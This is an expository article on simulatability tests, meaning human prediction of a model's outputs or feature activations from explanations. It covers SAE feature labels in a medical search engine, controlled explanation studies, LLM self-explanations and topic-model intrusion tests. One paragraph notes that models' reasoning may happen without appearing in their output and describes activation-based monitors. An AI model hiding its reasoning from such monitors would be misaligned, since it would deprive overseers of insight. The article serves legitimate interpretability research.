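# Simulatability tests with domain experts for interpretations of a model's learned structure

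## What does a simulatability test measure?

A simulatability test measures how well a person can predict what a machine-learning model will do, usually with the help of an explanation. The explanation may concern the whole model or one small part of it. For example, a clinician might read the label "kidney stones", which names what one internal component of a medical search engine detects, and then a passage reporting that urolithiasis worsens quality of life. The clinician then predicts whether the component will be active on that passage, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"). Urolithiasis means stones in the urinary tract, so most clinicians would presumably answer 4. They would be right, even though the passage never uses the phrase "kidney stones". The search engine, component and passage come from Bouchacourt and Brison's *Explanations that Transfer* (2026),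 which reports trials of the same form with five medical experts.

The correct answer in such a trial depends on what the model does. If the component had stayed inactive on the urolithiasis passage, "definitely yes" would have been wrong, even if the medical reasoning behind it was sound.

### From a property of models to a test of people

The term "simulatability" goes back to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), where it names a property of whole models. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The person works through the model itself, without using an explanation of it. Under this definition, a model's size matters more than its type. Lipton argued that a linear model with a great many inputs, or a deep decision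 tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The definition is ambiguous for trees, because a person could easily follow the path to one prediction in a tree with too many branches to understand as a whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) repeats the definition almost unchanged and limits the depth of its decision trees to satisfy it.

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) treats simulatability as a person's ability to reproduce a model's output from its input data, within a reasonable margin of error and a reasonable time. It also notes that there is no set protocol for measuring this. An earlier study of linear models scored the distance between a person's estimate and the model's actual output, while the 2020 paper's survey asked multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers.

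Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described two prediction tasks that later work has taken up. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, so someone who simulates a diagnostic model well will predict its misdiagnoses too. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count the word-intrusion test as forward simulation. In that test, people look for a word that doesn't belong, which an experimenter has added to a model's list. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output on the original input. The main version asks what would have to change for the model to give some other, desired output. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for variants, and in a common one the experimenter makes the change and the person predicts the new output. This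 variant is practical because each question has one right answer, whereas many different edits might produce a desired output.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. It asks whether the explanation helps them, for instance to catch more errors.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it at lower cost. Forward and counterfactual simulation belong here.
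- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes some formal property of the explanation, such as how few parts it has, and treats that as a stand-in for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where human experiments have already validated the kind of model in question.

The kidney-stones trial is hard to classify in this scheme. Its participants are experts, and Doshi-Velez and Kim count experts working on a simplified or partial task as application-grounded. But clinicians don't guess whether a component is active as part of their job. The real task would be finding the passage that answers a question about a patient, and skill at guessing is evidence about skill at that task only to the extent that the two are correlated. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the link between simple tasks and the work they represent among the field's open problems.

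### Units, features and their labels

A neural network consists of layers of units, often called neurons, and each unit computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it. Early attempts to explain a network's insides tried to work out what each unit responds to, but some units responded to more than one kind of thing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the best-known case, a unit in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

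The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network has more things to represent than it has units, so it represents them as overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across many units, and a feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one thing. Much of the field therefore turned from units to features, as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) recounts. That paper and Cammarata's both come from the interpretability company Goodfire and argue that the field gave up on units too soon. Cammarata traces the confusing units of that early image model largely to flaws in its architecture. After ordinary improvements, with no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret. If this holds for networks in general, experts may again read labels of units,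 but the test would hardly change.

Features do not come ready-made, and the usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a few active features out of thousands. In one version of Bouchacourt and Brison's search engine, an existing text model turns every query and every passage into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. From the embedding the SAE computes 3,072 scores, one per feature, keeps the 64 largest and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the embedding from what is left:

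z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the embedding, z the sparse code and x̂ the reconstruction. Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b so that x̂ comes close to x, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Bouchacourt and Brison added a second aim to the training, that the code of a query should resemble the codes of the passages relevant to it. (They call their features neurons, a word that other authors keep for the network's own units.)

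The code for the query "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" has at most 64 values above zero. The table lists four of them, next to the values of the same features on the urolithiasis passage and on a passage about a different disease, primary hyperparathyroidism, in which patients with kidney stones are a small subgroup.

| Label of the feature | Query | Urolithiasis passage | Hyperparathyroidism passage |
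|---|---|---|---|
| quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 |
| kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 |
| kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 |
| pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0.000 |

An SAE's features are numbered but not labeled, so someone has to work out that feature 206, for example, has to do with kidney stones. Bouchacourt and Brison used a language model for this. For each feature, they gave the model the five passages and five queries with the highest activity, plus two passages on which the feature was inactive. The model wrote a short topic label, a description of one or two sentences and up to ten keywords. A statement like this about what a unit or feature means is an interpretation. It is a hypothesis based on about a dozen examples, most of them extreme.

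### Three claims in one label

Lipton used a separate word, decomposability, for models in which each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A labelled feature is closer to that idea than to simulatability in the original sense, because reading the label "kidney stones" doesn't enable anyone to step through the search engine's calculations. The clinician's trial takes from simulatability the procedure of predicting and then checking. Exactly what the clinician predicts matters, because a two-word label can mean different things. It can mean that the feature is active on texts about kidney stones and inactive on others. It can mean that the feature has a particular effect on the output, here that it raises passages about kidney stones in the ranking. It can also mean that the feature stands for a concept of the field, here the disease as a urologist understands it,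 whatever name a text uses for it.

The clinician's task is activation prediction, which means using an interpretation to judge whether a feature will be active on a new input. This is forward simulation, except that the clinician predicts the activity of one feature instead of the model's output. It directly tests the interpretation's claim about which inputs activate the feature, but only over the range of passages sampled.

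Activation prediction gives no direct evidence of a feature's effect on the output. In this search engine, simple arithmetic gives that effect. The engine ranks passages by cosine similarity. Once the codes have the same length, this amounts to multiplying the query's value by the passage's value for every feature and adding up the products. The kidney-stones feature therefore contributes 0.502 × 0.486, or about 0.24, to the score of the urolithiasis passage, and about 0.17 to that of the hyperparathyroidism passage. This gives the urolithiasis passage, the better of the two, an advantage of 0.07. The quality-of-life feature gives it an advantage of 0.11, and so did more to rank it first. A clinician could answer every activation question correctly without knowing how much either feature affected the ranking.

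In most networks, a feature's activity passes through further layers before it reaches the output, so a researcher has to change the feature and see how the output changes. A test can ask people to predict the result. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* did something similar with much simpler models. To find out whether people understood the parts of a formula, it asked them how the formula behaves when one of its variables varies within an interval. The equivalent question for a clinician would be how the ranking changes when feature 206 is switched off.

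The claim about a concept falls in between, and its test depends heavily on which passages the experimenter picks. The urolithiasis passage is informative because the feature is active when the disease is present but the usual phrase is missing. Another of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples had the opposite result. The query asks what laboratory monitoring newborns need while they take oral retinoids, a family of drugs related to vitamin A. One highly relevant passage recommends blood lipid and liver function tests at the start of treatment, after a month and every three months from then on. Any clinician would call that laboratory monitoring, but the passage contains neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring", and the feature labelled "laboratory" is at zero.

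A zero means only that the feature was not among the 64 strongest, and one passage is weak evidence. Still, this feature seems to respond to particular words more than to the clinical idea. If every relevant passage in a test used the obvious words, the test would not reveal this difference, and the clinicians would score well on both features.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it convinces a reader. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) treats these as separate requirements and shows how an explanation can meet one without the other. For example, no teacher will find an explanation plausible if it gives a student's success on a problem as the model's reason for classifying the student as disengaged. The explanation may still be faithful, in which case the fault lies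 with the model, which may have picked up noise in its training data.

The opposite case, a label that is plausible but unfaithful, is harder to notice. In the table above, "pandemic impact" is a sensible label for a feature of a medical search engine, and it presumably fits the examples from which the language model wrote it. But the feature is also active on a query about kidney stones and on the urolithiasis passage, neither of which mentions a pandemic. Perhaps it responds to the impact of almost any condition on people's lives. The label is at best an incomplete account of when the feature is active. Rereading it would not reveal this, but a prediction task could, which is the main reason to prefer such a task to asking experts whether a label seems right.

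Pinto and Paquette go further and call forward simulation a very direct measurement of faithfulness because, they argue, nobody could predict accurately from an unfaithful explanation. That inference holds when people can reach the answer only through the explanation. This is nearly the case in their own questionnaire, which concerns a network that detects students "gaming" a piece of tutoring software. Participants see a grid of 24 variables over five student actions, labelled only v01 to v24, and compare it with the patterns the network has learned. Pinto and Paquette point out that people can succeed at this without understanding the model's purpose. Clinicians, however, understand the passage and may guess well for reasons that have little to do with the label.

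Whether such readings are correct now matters in practice. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the AI company Anthropic increasingly needs ways to inspect its models' internal activity, because more of their reasoning may go on without appearing in what they write. The company already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one such tool, in which one language model describes the activity and another reconstructs it from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The descriptions still read as plausible, and they became more informative during training in the team's quantitative evaluations.

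## Do explanations help people predict a model's outputs?

Clinicians may predict a feature's activity correctly because of its label or because of what they already knew. The same uncertainty arises when people predict a whole model's output, and most of the experiments that address it test predictions of outputs. Most people would guess that a sentiment classifier rates a scathing film review as negative, even without seeing an explanation of the classifier. A useful experiment has to measure how much more accurate people's predictions are with the explanation than without it.

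### A controlled test of five explanation methods

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to isolate that contribution. They tested 32 trained undergraduates, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and analysed 2,166 responses. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks on two tasks. One task was to classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to predict from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation at a time:

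- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and shows a few words or variables with their weights.
- Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction almost always stays the same.
- The prototype method uses a network that classifies by similarity to learned cases, and shows the most similar case.
- The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction flips, and shows the steps.
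- The composite method combines the other four.

In the forward simulation test, students first studied 16 examples with their true labels and the network's predictions. They then predicted the network's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds is the estimated effect of the explanations.

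In the counterfactual simulation test, students saw an input, its true label, the network's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output on the edited version. They did this first without explanations and then with an explanation of the original prediction. The network had classified one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The edit changed the opening to "Mostly just bothers" and kept the mention of a funny moment. LIME's explanation gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights that outweighed the negative weight of "sucks", which suggested that the prediction would stay the same. The prediction did stay the same, and five of six responses with LIME or prototype explanations were correct, up from three of six. For another review, Anchor's rule depended only on the word "bittersweet", which the edit removed, so the rule did not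 apply to the new version. Only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct, and no method improved on the round without explanations.

The table shows the change in accuracy for each method in percentage points, with the margin of the 95 percent confidence interval. The first two columns divide the responses by type of data, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.

| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
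|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

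Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant, and both are imprecise. LIME's gain on tabular data, for example, could be between about 2 and 20 points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons, so the evidence for either gain is modest. The evidence against the other methods is also weak, because most of the intervals include a gain of ten points.

The design may also inflate the gains a little. Everyone predicted first without explanations and then with them, and no group did both rounds without them. Part of any improvement could therefore come from seeing the same material a second time. Such practice would raise the results of every method, so the explanations themselves may have helped even less than the small average gains suggest.

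### What the four controls prevent

Hase and Bansal built four controls into the design, each of which blocks a way to score well without learning anything from an explanation.

The forward test used separate items for the explained examples and the test questions. A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the network's predicted probability, so a student who could see it during the test could read off the answer. Three earlier studies had used the same items for both purposes. A high score in such a test may show only that participants copied the answer from the explanation.

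The first round of predictions was a no-explanation control, in which students did the same prediction task without the explanations. They learned something about the network from seeing its predictions on 16 examples, and they brought their own sense of what a positive review sounds like. They reached 62.7 percent accuracy on text in this round, which would have been credited to the explanations if there had been no control.

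The sample was balanced by model correctness, so the network's right and wrong predictions appeared equally often. The film-review network was right 80.9 percent of the time. On a random sample of reviews, someone who could recognize a positive review but knew nothing about the network would predict about 81 percent of its outputs. On the balanced sample, the same person would score 50 percent. Balancing does not fully remove this advantage, because people and networks can make the same mistakes. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for LLM simulators, which are language models that take the human's place in the test. On several balanced datasets, simulators given only the task and the class names matched more than 70 percent of a model's outputs.

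Finally, students had to answer every question. An Anchor rule applies only to inputs that meet its condition. If students could skip other inputs, they might answer a few questions almost perfectly, and a rule that covers very little would look like an excellent explanation. An earlier test by the inventors of LIME and Anchor did not require students to answer every question or use balancing.

### Ratings, predictions and understanding

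Asking people to rate explanations is much easier than testing whether the explanations help them predict a model's outputs, but in Hase and Bansal's study the ratings were no substitute for the test. Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Composite explanations received some of the highest ratings, averaging 5.1 on tabular data, but raised accuracy there by only 0.3 percentage points. In the counterfactual test, which allowed ratings and answers to be compared item by item, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 on text was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. The range for tabular data was almost the same, so a weak relationship is possible.

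These results don't show why the explanations helped so little. They may have misrepresented the network, or they may have been sound but the students could not use them. To separate these possibilities, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, wrote the classifier's rule themselves. They showed 200 participants irregular curves. The class depended on one peak (class A) or valley (class B) at a random position, which was hard to find among others of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that supposedly decided the classification, but did not show which class to choose. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then classified 20 more without it.

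Baer and colleagues varied how much the highlighted region overlapped with the true one. With full overlap, participants predicted 69.0 percent of the classifications, where guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy was 62.5 percent with 85 percent overlap, 54.4 percent with 70 percent, and 52.5 percent with 55 percent. The first drop was statistically inconclusive, but the losses at 70 and 55 percent overlap were clear. Unfaithful explanations therefore make prediction harder. Even with full overlap, though, some participants stayed close to chance, while others scored very high.

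Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps named the peaks and valleys when asked what the classifier used. Another 31 named something else, such as the overall trend of the curve. Some of the people who named the wrong pattern had predicted accurately, so people can apparently predict the classifier's outputs without correctly identifying the rule it follows. Ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps, which makes it difficult to use ratings to find out whether an explanation is correct.

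### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Users who can predict a model's outputs might notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this, with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw the weights and others did not. For each ordinary apartment, every version predicted the same rounded price.

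The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the real price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its outputs best, and people who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst. Showing the weights therefore helped only with the smaller model. Even there, predicting the model better did not lead people to use it better. They followed it no more closely than people using the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although most people would have done better on ordinary apartments by following the model.

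The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price for the apartment was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, had the same result.

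Part of the reason may be that people without the weights mispredicted the model. They expected it to take the odd layout into account, guessed too low, and still had this low guess in front of them when they estimated the real price, which may have helped them. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the difference also appeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to predict the model. In that experiment, it essentially disappeared once a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment itself.

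Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a prediction task with a real decision. Both used 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognized. In the prediction task, 183 people predicted the AI's judgment. In the decision task, 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations.

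People predicted the AI's outputs with 64 percent accuracy whether its explanations listed ingredients or showed similar meals, and 62 percent of them preferred the AI that showed similar meals. Among people who made real decisions with the AI, 63 percent preferred the one that listed ingredients, but the lists left them worse at catching its errors. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, they judged 48 percent of meals correctly with the lists and 63 percent with the similar meals. The prediction task did not reveal this difference.

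Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. The result of a small follow-up is consistent with this. When 11 people thought aloud while making the decisions, which presumably made them attend to the explanations, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task.

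Participants in the prediction task saw the true fat content of each meal, and the AI was right 75 percent of the time. Anyone who always gave the true answer would therefore have scored about 75 percent, but participants scored only 64 percent. Such a test may be too crude to detect a difference between explanations, and one with equal numbers of correct and incorrect AI answers might have been more sensitive. The experiment shows that a prediction task can give misleading results, but not how often a well-controlled one would.

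### When language models explain themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in ordinary prose. They may reason step by step before they answer, which is known as chain of thought, or justify the answer afterwards. Suppose that a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this kind of inference into two measures. Let C* be the set of new questions for which a reader can infer the model's answer from the explanation:

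precision = (1 / |C*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)], summed over all questions x′ in C*

generality = 1 − the average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different questions in C*

Here h(x′) is the answer the reader infers, o(x′) is the model's actual answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The function α measures how similar two questions are, for example by the words they share. Precision is the share of inferences that are correct, and generality is high when the explanation supports inferences about very different questions. Both are needed. In the penguin example, "All birds can fly" covers many questions, but if the model answers that penguins cannot fly, the reader's inference will be wrong.

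Human readers tested explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts to answer. Precision was about 80 percent, which Chen and colleagues consider low for questions with two possible answers. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then denied that pork belly is hard to find there. Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility. Their correlation was at most 0.02, whereas different readers' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at almost 0.4.

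The 80 percent figure does not show how much the explanations helped, because the study had no control condition without explanations. The models answered about 76 percent of the original questions correctly, so readers who knew the relevant facts might have come close to 80 percent without explanations. Readers could also skip questions for which the explanation implied no answer. They did rely on the explanations, though, since precision fell from 83 to 38 percent when Chen and colleagues made the models justify the answer the models had not chosen.

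Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing control, a phase without explanations. Their 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first after seeing only the original question and GPT-4's answer to it, then after seeing its explanation as well. Each time, they had to choose "yes" or "no" and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

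Hong and Roth suspected the result would depend on how the follow-up questions were written. Three of the seven sets of questions came directly from language models. The other four applied ideas from pragmatics, the study of how wording and context affect what people take a sentence to mean. One replaced a key term with a synonym or a broader term, and another swapped words such as "all" and "some". A third added relevant facts to the question. The fourth changed an assumption behind it, for example by asking what would happen if France had a president instead of a king.

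| Follow-up questions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity word | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the overall gain was only two percentage points, or about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. People still became much more confident in their predictions, with the average rising from 3.21 to 4.38. Accuracy depended far more on the choice of questions than on the explanations, and ranged from 36 to 82 percent before anyone had seen an explanation.

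The participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation tended to help when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a vivid but irrelevant detail misled people. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

Language models that judged the same kind of material gained far more than the people did. But the models, unlike the people, could decline to guess, and part of their gain came from declining less often once they had an explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that self-explanations help language models predict another model's behaviour. Even a real gain may depend little on knowledge of the particular model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth found that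 a Llama model's reasoning raised an LLM simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points when the simulator predicted that same model and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted other models, so most of the useful information was evidently about the questions.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates were given eight science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer judged 53.8 percent of cases correctly. Seeing the full reasoning raised this to 60.4 percent, as did seeing an explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

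The two groups reached the same score in different ways. People who saw the reasoning accepted 76 percent of the correct answers, up from 61 percent, but judging by the published figures, they also accepted about 55 percent of the wrong ones, slightly more than people who saw no explanation. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 68 percent of the correct answers and about 47 percent of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. This goes somewhat too far, because the traces mainly increased acceptance of correct answers, and with about 100 judgments of each kind per group, the differences on wrong answers could be noise. Still, there is no sign in these results that the traces helped people spot errors.

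### From outputs to features

Two of Hase and Bansal's controls apply without change when experts predict a feature's activity. The test passages must not include the examples used to write the label, since success on those would mean little. Experts must also answer every question, because a clinician who could skip unclear passages might judge only those that mention kidney stones by name.

The no-explanation control is harder to transfer because it assumes that people can make a sensible guess without help. Anyone can read a film review and guess how a network will classify it, but a clinician who knows only that a feature is number 206 can do no better than follow the base rate, or how often the feature is active on ordinary inputs. Bouchacourt and Brison's medical search engine limits active features to 64 out of 3,072, so the average feature is active on about 2 percent of texts. On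 a random sample, a clinician who always answered "inactive" would typically be right 98 percent of the time. Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages would reduce this to 50 percent, but then almost any label would be better than none. A more demanding control would show clinicians both active and inactive passages without the label. Hase and Bansal's students likewise saw 16 of the network's predictions before their first round.

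Balancing by model correctness has no direct equivalent for features. A review is positive or negative whatever the network predicts, so the network can be wrong about it, but a feature is simply active or inactive. The closest thing to an error is a passage on which an ordinary reading of the label leads to the wrong prediction, as with the "laboratory" feature and the passage about blood lipid and liver function tests. Including enough of these passages is the closest substitute for balancing.

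The findings on ratings do not depend on whether people can guess the output, so they are also a reason for caution about experts' ratings of labels. The experiments with apartments and meals are relevant too, because a clinician who predicts a feature's activity perfectly may still not notice that the search engine has ranked a poor passage first. Testing this would require showing clinicians the ranking and asking them to look for mistakes.

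## Can people tell what a learned topic or an image unit responds to?

Researchers asked people to interpret learned categories long before SAEs came into use, starting with topics. A topic model learns a set of topics from a large collection of documents, without a predefined list of subjects, and estimates the mixture of topics in each document. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and researchers usually show it as a list of its most probable words. One topic from a collection of *New York Times* articles includes "play", "film", "movie", "theater", "director" and "stage". Like SAE features, topics come without labels, so a reader has to infer from the list that this one concerns the performing arts.

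Until 2009, researchers mostly compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to documents it has not seen. This measures how well the model predicts words, but not whether people can make sense of its topics. Papers usually printed a few example topics as evidence that people could understand them.

### Finding the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) replaced the printed examples with two tests. In word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but highly probable in another, so it doesn't stand out just because it is rare. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", because the other five are all animals. In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", no five words belong together, so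 people have to guess, and about one in six guesses will be right. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

Topic intrusion tests the link between topics and documents. A person reads the title and first few sentences of a document and sees four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three of them are the topics with the largest shares in the document, according to the model. The fourth is a random choice from the topics with low shares, and the person has to find it. The score takes into account how strongly a wrong answer conflicts with the model:

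topic log odds = (1/S) · Σ [log θ(true intruder) − log θ(topic chosen by person s)], summed over all S people

Here θ is the share of the document that the model assigns to a topic. A person who picks the true intruder contributes 0, the best possible value. If the model gives the true intruder 1 percent of the document and the topic the person chose instead 20 percent, the contribution is about −3.0. Topic intrusion comes close to activation prediction because people have to judge which topics the model assigns to a particular document, whereas word intrusion tests only whether a topic's strongest words belong together.

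Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 or 150 topics, on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight crowd workers did each task. The correlated topic model, which also learns which topics tend to occur together, generally had the best held-out likelihood, but people did worst with its topics on both tests. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) did best on word intrusion in most cases. Across all the models, people tended to score lower on the tests when the held-out likelihood was better.

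The correlated model's topics may have been more readable than its low score suggests. Chang and colleagues point out that the intruder for one of its topics may come from a closely related topic, which makes the intruder harder to spot.

Seven of the eight workers failed to identify the intruder in one LDA topic. The topic's five most probable words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and these workers chose "taxis" as the intruder. They had no way to see why the model grouped it with the others. Taxis may well be a political subject in a New York newspaper, and a reporter on city politics might have kept the word.

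Early versions of the tests required too much encyclopedic knowledge, so Chang and colleagues removed all proper nouns from the texts before training the models. This was fairer to crowd workers, but it also took away many of the words a specialist would use to recognize a topic.

### Automatic scores in place of people

Human tests cost time and money, so developers of topic models looked for a score that a computer could calculate. The usual choice became normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

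NPMI(w₁, w₂) = log[P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) · P(w₂))] / −log P(w₁, w₂)

P(w₁, w₂) is the probability that both words occur in the same short stretch of text, typically ten words, in a large reference collection. NPMI is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that never occur apart. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words. In 2014, Lau and colleagues found that such scores correlate with human judgments, and developers came to rely on the scores alone.

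Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined 40 papers that introduced neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested the claim on people. The evidence that NPMI, an automated measure of coherence, agrees with people's judgments came from older models, whose topics often look quite different from those of neural models.

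Hoyle and colleagues therefore compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. At least fifteen crowd workers judged each topic, because the team calculated that the eight used in the 2009 study were too few to detect differences between models reliably. Some workers did word intrusion and others rated topics on a three-point scale. One of the neural models clearly had the best NPMI score, and LDA came second. People found 70 to 80 percent of the intruders for each model. The neural model with the best NPMI score did somewhat better than LDA on word intrusion, but LDA's topics were rated higher.

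To estimate how often an automatic score misleads, the team repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two competing models. Depending on the texts and the human test, 31 to 48 percent of the differences that were significant by NPMI did not appear in people's answers. Even with the best automatic score, about one in five significant differences did not appear.

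Part of the disagreement came from vocabulary. NPMI is high for rare words that nearly always occur together, such as "spore", "basidia", "mycologist" and "hyphae". These words formed a neural model's topic about fungi, which a mycologist would presumably have understood easily. Crowd workers said they knew most of the words only about 70 percent of the time for the neural model with the best NPMI, compared with over 90 percent for LDA and the other neural model. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who did not know the words, human scores for the model with the best NPMI rose substantially.

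Other topics consisted of ordinary words but made sense only to someone who knew the collection. One LDA topic contained "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "market", "listed", "broker" and "weeks", which came from the newspaper's real estate listings. Another, with "condolences", "heartfelt" and "board of directors", came from obituaries. For each topic, only 23 percent of people found the intruder, compared with 17 percent expected from guessing. A low score can therefore mean either that a topic is incoherent or that its readers lack the knowledge to see the connection. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that researchers should decide who the relevant readers are before designing the test, since people who use topic models usually know the field.

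### Readers who know the field

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, ran word intrusion on topics learned from 16,917 articles in eight philosophy of science journals, published between 1931 and 2017. The readers were ten undergraduate philosophy students trained in the subject. Six methods each produced three models, with about 10, 25 and 50 topics. Five of the students looked for the intruder among five words, in 55 topics per method.

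The automatic score, a relative of NPMI, again predicted the students' performance poorly. Top2Vec had the highest automatic coherence at every size, but the students found only 69.3 percent of its intruders, the lowest share of the six methods. They found 90.0 percent of the intruders for BERTopic, the highest share, although it had the second-lowest coherence. The confidence intervals for individual models are wide, so the exact order of the six methods is uncertain, but the gap between these two is more than 20 points.

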